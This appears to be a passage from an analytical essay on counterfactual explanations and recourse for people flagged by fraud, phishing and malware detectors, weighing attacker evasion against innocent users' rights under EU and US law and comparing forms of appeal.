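Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, object to using the same radius ε for everybody. If no change smaller than ε can alter a verdict, nobody can get recourse through a smaller change, including people who only just missed approval. They tested methods that let the radius vary. One method increases a training case's radius when an attack on that case fails and reduces the radius when an attack succeeds. Another, called max-margin training, pushes the decision boundary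 away from correctly classified cases.

On census incomes and two credit datasets, max-margin training made the models moderately more robust and recourse almost no harder. Hardy and colleagues call this unintuitive. In a detector it would be suspicious, because flagged thieves could presumably reverse a verdict as easily as before if flagged customers could. One possible explanation is that the attacks were tried on all the test cases, while recourse was measured only for people with unfavourable verdicts. Some of the extra robustness may therefore protect favourable verdicts, which doesn't stop an attacker from reversing an unfavourable one.

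They also argue that institutions shouldn't offer changes that merely fool the model, but accept that such changes are hard to identify in tables of data.

### Which features should an explanation mention?

Drebin flagged two invented apps with identical features, a malicious one that secretly sent expensive texts and an honest messaging app. An explanation could mention the code that sends texts or the web address that both apps contact:

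| Change | Malware author | Honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the code that sends texts | Loses the income from the malware | Loses the point of the app |
| Switch to a new web address | Evades the detector | Corrects a false positive |

The first explanation gives the attacker little, but the honest developer can't use it. The second helps both. Improvement-focused causal recourse would favour the first kind of advice, and *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that such advice remains valid after people act on it, whereas ordinary counterfactual advice may not.

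A third kind of feature, easy for innocent people to change but hard for attackers, might avoid this dilemma. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) lists several reasons a change can be hard for an attacker. The change may require more equipment or hacked computers, or so much extra activity that the attack becomes easier to spot. A bank or an antivirus company can't learn from this list how hard the change would be for an honest person.

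### Features that take time to change

Phishing websites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, have some features that a criminal can change in an hour and others that take months. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) rated the assumed effort of each kind of change, with 1 meaning that a phisher can make it within a day and 4 meaning several weeks. Using a collection of 11,055 real and fake websites, they then found the way to get each phishing site past four detectors with the least effort.

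The detectors were between 93% and 97% accurate, but the median cost of evading each one was only 2. Most of the changes involved three features: where the page's links led, where its forms sent data, and its security certificate. No choice of model can fix this by itself, because if half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single change that costs 1, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than 1.

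Explanations might not make much difference to such an attacker. A simple search that could test the detector only 50 times did nearly as well as an exact search. With a budget of 2, the share of sites that failed to get through was at most eight percentage points higher with the simple search.

Allagan and colleagues also tried eight features that were mostly slow to change, such as the age of the web address and the amount of traffic. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%, yet the median cost of evasion was still 2, because the eight included the certificate. Using these features helped only when the researchers assumed that phishers had no time to make the slow ones look fully legitimate. Between 17% and 19% of the phishing sites then could not evade the three detectors built from decision trees, though all of them could still evade the simplest detector.

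Suppose a site owner is told, "We would have cleared your site if its address had been six months older." An honest shop can wait, even if it loses customers in the meantime. MacKenzie similarly left his site alone for six weeks, among other steps, before a new version went through. A phisher usually can't wait that long, since earlier research cited by Allagan and colleagues found that half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours. But a phisher who breaks into an old website gets an old address without waiting.

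### Features that require the source code

Gimenez and colleagues found a comparable difference between developers and some malware users. Criminals often rent or buy malware without its source code, the text a program is built from. They can add things to the file with ready-made tools but can't easily remove functions it uses. An honest developer has the source code and can do both.

A detector is monotone if a higher value of any feature can only make a file look more suspicious. If the attacker can also only increase the features, nothing they add will get a flagged file cleared. A counterfactual explanation from such a detector always includes lowering at least one feature, as in "We would have cleared this program if it had imported 20 fewer functions." A developer may be able to make that change, but a criminal who has only the finished file can't.

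The researchers chose 40 features that are hard for such a criminal to reduce and compared them with a standard set of several thousand. They tried eight attacks on each of 200 malware files. The table gives the share of files on which every attack failed and a score for how well the detector separates malware from harmless files, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Separation, standard features | Attacks failed | Separation, chosen features | Attacks failed |
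|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 81% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 75% | 0.92 | 99% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.93 | 73.5% | 0.76 | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.87 | 71.5% | 0.69 | 100% |

Only the monotone detectors with the chosen features have a guarantee, but they are much worse at recognising malware. The ordinary random forest (a large collection of decision trees) is a better compromise, but some of its counterfactuals may involve additions that any attacker could make.

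The guarantee also doesn't cover the people who write malware, since they have the source code. They might be able to get a file cleared without removing anything harmful. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that deleting things is often easy for an attacker, so its defence covers deletions as well as additions.

A less drastic option is to let easily changed features affect only doubtful cases. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a rule under which changing any one of these features can't clear a case that the detector is, say, 98% sure is malicious. Explanations for those cases would have to involve something harder to change. Explanations for less certain cases could still suggest easy changes. This would help attackers as well as innocent people, but if the detector's confidence is accurate, a larger share of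 these cases would be innocent.

### Proof of identity

A cardholder whose payment is blocked can prove who she is, which a thief with only her card details can't do. The bank could tell her, "We would have let this payment through if you had confirmed it in our app." This is a counterfactual explanation, but it leaves out the amount, the shop and any threshold. Confirming the payment takes her a few seconds, while a thief would first have to get into her phone or her account.

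Suppose the invented bank sends this message for every payment it blocks, and the confirmation lets through 60% of the legitimate payments but only 5% of the fraudulent ones. The bank saves £59,940 in wrongful blocks and loses £22,500 to fraud. It would still gain overall if up to 13% of the fraudulent payments got through. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why making the confirmation much harder for thieves than for customers matters more than keeping the message secret.

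The explanation works because the confirmation is new evidence about the true label. The customer had already authorised the payment, and her confirmation gives the bank a reason to believe that. But she learns nothing about why the detector flagged her. If the detector had the wrong home address for her, she would keep confirming payments without finding out.

Identity checks also don't stop fraud when the real account holder makes the transfer. Someone who unknowingly passes on stolen money can prove who he is, and so can a customer whom a fraudster has talked into making a payment. Other innocent customers can't complete the check because they have no smartphone or can't get into their account, so they need an appeal or a human reviewer instead.

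For software, identity is weaker evidence because a known developer can still distribute malware. A check that once deterred criminals can also become easy to pass. Allagan and colleagues count a website's security certificate among the cheap features because anyone can now get one for free within a day. A basic certificate proves only that the applicant controls the web address, so a phisher who registered the address can get one.

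## What recourse can flagged users be offered?

A flagged person's legal rights depend heavily on what the detector flagged. Someone refused credit by a computer can demand an explanation in the European Union and a list of reasons in the United States. A shopper whose card stops working has weaker rights, and the developer of a blocked program may have none.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

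Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

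Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law and is not binding by itself. Lawyers argued over this difference for years, and Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations during the debate. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

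The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the company had actually judged that she couldn't be relied on to make the monthly payments.

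The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The main purpose is to let people give their side and contest the decision. Contesting a decision was one of the three purposes Wachter and colleagues had in mind, and it doesn't involve advice on what to change.

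An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data produce the same value. The expert also wanted her to see the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. Disclosing this much about a fraud detector would come close to publishing the model.

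The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the law, because most people couldn't understand them. It suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but the Court only permits them. The Court also doesn't mention the smallest change, so a bank would have some choice about which variations to describe. For the account flagged for three transfers to new payees and two new devices, with a fraud score of 2a + b − 4, the bank could say that two fewer transfers would have cleared it. Or it could say that the account would still have been flagged without the new devices, since its score would have been 2. The second answer gives no threshold, though a fraudster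 could infer from it that the transfers mattered.

### When these rights cover a detector

CK's case was about credit, and it isn't clear how much of the judgment applies to fraud. A blocked camera purchase may not significantly affect a customer who can use another card, but a frozen account that holds her wages almost certainly does. The Court didn't discuss how serious the effect has to be, but the case concerned a €10 phone contract, which suggests that the threshold isn't very high.

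The decision must also be solely automated. Banks employ analysts to review flagged payments, but a detector usually has to block a card payment before anyone can look at it. That block is automated even if a person lifts it an hour later.

The rules still apply when a company buys the score from someone else. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that judgment, calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A firm that sells fraud scores to online shops might therefore owe explanations to people it has never dealt with.

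Recital 71 lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which national law can authorise automated decisions. A bank acting under such a law would have to follow that law's safeguards, which may differ from the standard ones.

The GDPR gives software developers less protection. It covers living people and data about them, so a company whose program gets flagged has no claim under it. An individual like MacKenzie, the engineer whose simulation program Microsoft's systems blocked, would have to argue that the verdict on his file was a decision about him. His name in the certificate might help, but a malware detector mostly measures features of the program.

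### What a bank can keep secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally ruled out access when an answer would reveal one. The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person gets to see.

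A fraud detector's thresholds fit the EU's definition of a trade secret well. A trade secret must be secret, valuable because it is secret, and protected by reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and a threshold loses much of its value once thieves know it. The judgment therefore gives banks a way to protect sensitive details, but it does not let them automatically refuse every request on this ground.

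The procedure is far too slow to help someone whose payment has been blocked. The EU judgment on what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose came more than five years after the Austrian ruling that the company had broken the law.

Article 23 of the GDPR also allows national and EU law to restrict the right directly for purposes such as preventing crime, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. Such a law must normally provide for telling people about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

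The EU's second Payment Services Directive contains the rule that best fits a blocked card. Under Article 68, a bank that blocks a card because it suspects fraud must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, at the latest immediately afterwards. The bank can withhold this information if sharing it would compromise security or break another law. A reason such as "We think someone else may be using your card" seems to be enough. The article doesn't require the bank to say which features raised the suspicion or what would have lowered it.

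Money laundering is the clearest case in which another law forbids answering a flagged user. Article 39 of the EU's anti-money-laundering directive bans a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities or that it is, or may be, examining them for money laundering. American law similarly bans a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction as suspicious. Lawmakers call this tipping off, and a suspect who is tipped off can move the money or destroy records before investigators arrive.

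A ban on tipping off suspected money launderers can also affect explanations that have nothing to do with laundering. If a bank gives a detailed counterfactual for every blocked transfer except those it suspects of laundering, customers who get no explanation can guess why. To avoid tipping them off, the bank has to give general answers to many innocent customers as well, or use wording that fits either case.

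### Does the AI Act cover fraud detectors?

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it if the decision has significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, the article also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called for this right, and its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must be good enough for people to use them to challenge decisions.

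Article 86 applies only to systems listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and most fraud detectors aren't listed there. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the exemption to any system whose main intended use is detecting fraud, such as a tool that spots forged bank statements in loan applications. The exemption still holds if the lender then uses the tool's output in a credit score.

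A fraud detector for card payments doesn't need the exception, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. Other fraud detectors count as high-risk. The table follows the draft guidelines and the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Lender's tool for spotting forged documents | No |
| Bank's money-laundering detector | Only if it also assesses creditworthiness |
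| Health insurer's tool for checking claims | No |
| Tool that prices health insurance and also detects fraud | Yes |
| Public authority's tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud | Yes |

The last row is there because a flag can delay or stop a benefit that someone depends on, even though a case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent. A flag can also freeze a bank account that someone depends on, so it's a little odd that the Act treats the two cases so differently. Article 86 would give a benefit claimant an explanation, while a bank customer has to rely on the GDPR for one.

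It is less clear whether detectors used by employers and delivery platforms count as high-risk. The draft guidelines treat permanently suspending a worker's platform account as ending their employment, which is on the high-risk list, but they exclude systems that monitor workers only to protect a company's property. A detector that closes a courier's account for faking deliveries seems to fit both descriptions.

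Annex III doesn't list malware detectors. It does list safety systems for critical infrastructure such as power grids, but Article 86 excludes those.

It is also unclear when the right takes effect. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and the appointment of national regulators were late, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the delayed part of Chapter III, so the right arguably covers no systems until December 2027.

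Even then, the Act won't cover high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's law firm briefing *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, so a claimant flagged by an old benefit-fraud detector could wait nearly four more years.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. For fraud, the most likely example is a decision in which an official relied on the detector but also used their own judgement.

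### Removed apps and suspended accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store content for their users, including app stores and social networks. Under Article 17, a company that removes content or suspends an account for breaking the law or the company's rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, how the user can appeal, and whether the company used automated means. The company doesn't have to tell the user what change would have avoided the decision.

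Users can then complain to the platform for at least six months. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the answer, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. A user who is still unsatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. (Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints.)

This law takes some account of attackers. Companies don't have to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes, which covers much of what spammers do. Platforms also have to warn people who keep making obviously unfounded complaints and, if they continue, stop handling their complaints for a while. That makes it harder to use the complaints system to test what gets through.

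Under these rules, an app store that removed MacKenzie's program would have to explain the removal. An antivirus program that blocks the same file on a user's computer isn't storing anything for MacKenzie, so its maker doesn't have to give him a statement. The antivirus block may do him more harm, because it applies wherever people download the program.

### Reasons without thresholds

American credit law takes an approach that is older than counterfactual explanations and reveals less. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice with the main reasons, in practice no more than four. The official sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income". The reasons must be the real ones, but the lender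 doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

The official guidance suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that average.

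Suppose the first method is applied to the flagged account, and that accounts which only just clear the fraud check average one transfer to a new payee and 1.5 new devices. The flagged account's three transfers add 6 points to its score, 4 more than the average for those accounts, and its two devices add 2 points, 0.5 more than the average. The main reason given is therefore "number of transfers to new payees". A counterfactual explanation would include the same feature, but would also state that two fewer such transfers would have been enough to clear the check.

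The two methods won't always agree. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons show where an applicant is weakest, while counterfactuals show what is easiest to change. A counterfactual can therefore omit an important reason. A bank's detector might give a lot of weight to a customer's region, but if a smaller payment would have gone through, the counterfactual includes only the amount, and the customer never learns that her region counted against her. This matters in American credit law because the statute behind the notices is meant to prevent discrimination.

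Lenders must send the notices in some cases of suspected fraud. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, has no general exception for them, so a lender that refuses an application because the payslips look forged still has to give a reason. "Unable to verify income" would often be true and uninformative to a forger. But refusing to authorise a purchase at the till generally doesn't count as adverse action under the regulation, so the holidaymaker whose camera purchase was blocked would get no notice unless the bank also closed her account or cut her credit.

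### How companies handle appeals

Microsoft's process for developers, mentioned earlier, relies on the file they submit and doesn't require Microsoft to say what looked suspicious. This suits a developer who only wants one harmless file unblocked, but it's less helpful to someone like MacKenzie, who kept releasing new builds and needed to know what to avoid in the next one.

Submitting a file is also unattractive to a malware author. If the detector flagged the program on weak evidence, the malware analysts who review the appeal may find much stronger evidence, a risk that an honest developer doesn't face. Few other forms of recourse inherently deter attackers more than innocent people.

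Banks can usually settle a card dispute quickly by asking the customer whether she made the payment. Frozen accounts and blocked transfers are harder because the account holder may be the suspect. In Britain, a customer who can't resolve the problem with the bank can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers and can order the bank to put things right. The ombudsman can examine the bank's reasons without sharing all of them with the customer, much as a court can under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

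The share of a detector's decisions that a company reverses on appeal is an unreliable measure of the detector's accuracy because it depends on who appeals. The European bank described by Mestre and colleagues flags about 3,900 payments a day, of which 29% are legitimate. If half of the innocent customers appeal but only 5% of the fraudsters do, the bank gets about 570 appeals a day from innocent people and 140 from fraudsters. Analysts who decide every case correctly would then reverse 80% of the decisions they review, even though most of the original flags were right.

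The same selection makes appeals a good use of analysts' time. An analyst who reviewed flagged payments at random would find that less than a third were legitimate, compared with four in five of the appealed payments. At ten minutes each, 710 appeals would take about 118 hours, or a full working day for 16 analysts. A bank that processes 4.2 million payments a day could staff this work.

### The case for a right to recourse

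Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that people have an interest in recourse that goes deeper than the reasons companies might have for offering appeals, such as legal requirements or keeping customers. They call recourse a modally robust good, meaning that it provides its benefits across many ways things might have gone. For example, a friend who would help you move house only in good weather is less of a friend than one who would also come in the rain, even if the day turns out to be sunny.

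Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse as a systematic process for reversing unfavourable decisions across a range of possible situations. In a summary of the paper, Alfano (2023) calls it a capacity, which is clearer because people can have a capacity without using it. A customer whose bank has never blocked her card is still better off if she could get a mistaken block lifted.

"The Philosophical Basis of Algorithmic Recourse" argues that recourse supports two essential parts of a good life. The first is agency over time, the ability to make plans and carry them out. Someone who pays for a holiday in advance needs to know that a false alarm won't leave her unable to buy food there. The second is trust, since it's hard to rely on an institution whose mistakes can't be corrected. The paper also argues that recourse should work for the people who are worst off. A false positive harms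 someone with a single bank account and no savings much more than someone with three credit cards.

If this is right, a counterfactual explanation is a rather weak form of recourse. It describes one change that would have reversed one verdict, and it may be no use if the detector later makes a different mistake. A well-run appeals process can deal with many kinds of mistake, including ones nobody predicted.

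When applied to detectors, the argument should focus on whether a wrongly flagged person can get the verdict reversed. Most of the payments that the European bank blocks are fraudulent, and nobody thinks the bank ought to respect a thief's interest in reversing those decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues on its page about recourse research that a right to recourse has to be weighed against its effects on other people and on properties such as security. For a fraud detector, those people include the customers whose money it protects.

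### Objections to counterfactuals as recourse

Barocas and colleagues doubt that counterfactual explanations can provide recourse. Their first complaint is that these explanations describe changes to features rather than actions a person can take. A rejected loan applicant who needs a higher income might change jobs, which resets her length of employment to zero. If the model also counts that feature, she could earn more and still be refused. She would have had no warning, because the explanation didn't mention that her length of employment mattered. They treat gaming as a special case of this gap between features and actions, in which the applicant changes a feature in a way the institution didn't expect.

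Innocent people can fall into this trap with a detector too. A customer who splits a large transfer into several small ones because the bank objected to the amount may trigger a rule about frequent transfers and look more like a criminal to the bank than she did before.

A second problem is how to measure the distance between two cases. Counterfactual methods usually scale each feature by how much it varies in the data, so one lender might treat an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another as equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. That difficulty also differs between people, so an explanation that suits one person may be useless to another.

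A company also doesn't know what else is going on in someone's life. A lender might, in its explanation, advise a person to stay in her job when she is about to leave for one with better health insurance. The company could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, since the explanation was supposed to give her more control over her life. Banks that look for fraud already collect a great deal of data about their customers, and improving their explanations would give them a reason to collect more.

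Barocas and colleagues also object that such explanations tend to assume two possible outcomes, when many decisions have more. A lender sets an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, so it has to choose which rate its counterfactual will show the applicant how to get, and it might choose the most profitable one. A bank that suspects fraud can block a payment, delay it, ask for confirmation or close the account, so a customer who follows an explanation of how to avoid a block may still have the payment delayed.

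Several counterfactuals usually fit the same decision, and choosing which one people see gives the company power over them. A bank that wants more people to use its app could always recommend confirming payments there, even when a smaller payment would have gone through. In fraud detection, this discretion is also useful because it lets the bank leave out the explanations that would help thieves most.

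The remedies other researchers propose tend to make the security problem worse. Companies could offer several explanations at once, or an interactive tool that lets people try out different changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that either might reveal enough to reconstruct the model, and they expect companies worried about gaming to refuse. Wachter and colleagues had suggested treating each counterfactual as a promise that the company must keep even if it later changes the model. That would help a borrower, but a bank could hardly promise to clear any payment under £120 in the cardholder's home country, because a thief could rely on the promise too.

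Barocas and colleagues make three proposals. Companies should disclose how they generate their explanations. Lawmakers should consider requiring companies to act in the recipient's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. Researchers should study what people do with explanations. The second proposal would be awkward for a bank, because it can't owe that duty to a thief and may not know whether the recipient is one.

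### Comparing four forms of recourse

*From Explanation to Recommendation (2022)* observes that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, because people differ in their goals and situations. People flagged by a detector also differ in honesty. The table compares what each form of recourse offers to an innocent person and to an attacker.

| Form of recourse | Innocent person | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
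| Counterfactual | Learns a change that would have cleared the case | Learns the same change, often with its threshold |
| General reasons | Can spot wrong data and argue against the verdict | Learns which features to vary |
| New evidence | Can show that the case is legitimate | Gains little without faking or stealing the evidence |
| Human review | Gets a decision from someone who can look beyond the features | Gets another attempt and a person to deceive |

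A counterfactual is the only one of the four forms of recourse that an innocent person can use without the company's further cooperation. That is valuable to a developer who needs to release a program today or a customer at a till late at night, but it also makes counterfactuals easy for an attacker to use.

A general reason tells a flagged user which feature caused the flag but hides the threshold. How much this hinders a fraudster depends on the feature. If a bank tells him only that the number of transfers to new payees was the problem, he can try two transfers instead of three, fail, and succeed with one, so hiding the number adds only one attempt. A payment amount is harder to guess. A thief whose £500 purchase failed might try £250, then £125, and get through only at about £60 if the limit is £120. Each failure gives the bank another reason to cancel the card. An innocent customer who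 wants to contest the verdict has little need for the threshold. Once she knows that the transfers caused the flag, she can explain that she has just moved house and paid a builder, a plumber and a removal firm.

Submitting new evidence works differently because it concerns the true label. The customer shows the builder's invoice, and the bank learns something that wasn't in its features. The bank doesn't have to reveal anything about the detector beyond the kind of proof it will accept. But some innocent people will find evidence hard to provide. Someone who pays relatives in cash-poor villages, for example, may have no invoices. Professional fraudsters can also forge good invoices, especially with AI tools that produce realistic documents in seconds.

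Human review covers people who don't have the right documents, and mistakes that nobody planned for. It is slower, and a reviewer who sees only the detector's score will tend to agree with it, so reviewers need other information and the authority to overrule the detector. A confident liar can also persuade them, a risk that a purely automated system doesn't have in the same form.

A bank could combine these options by giving the customer general reasons and a list of acceptable evidence, and giving the full counterfactual to the analyst who reviews her appeal. The analyst could see that only the £120 limit and the foreign shop had prevented approval, and check her travel booking. If the dispute went further, a regulator or court could see the same explanation, as the Dun & Bradstreet judgment allows. The customer would have to trust the bank's account of its own detector. CK had good reason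 to distrust the company's account, since the information she received pointed to the opposite of its actual decision.
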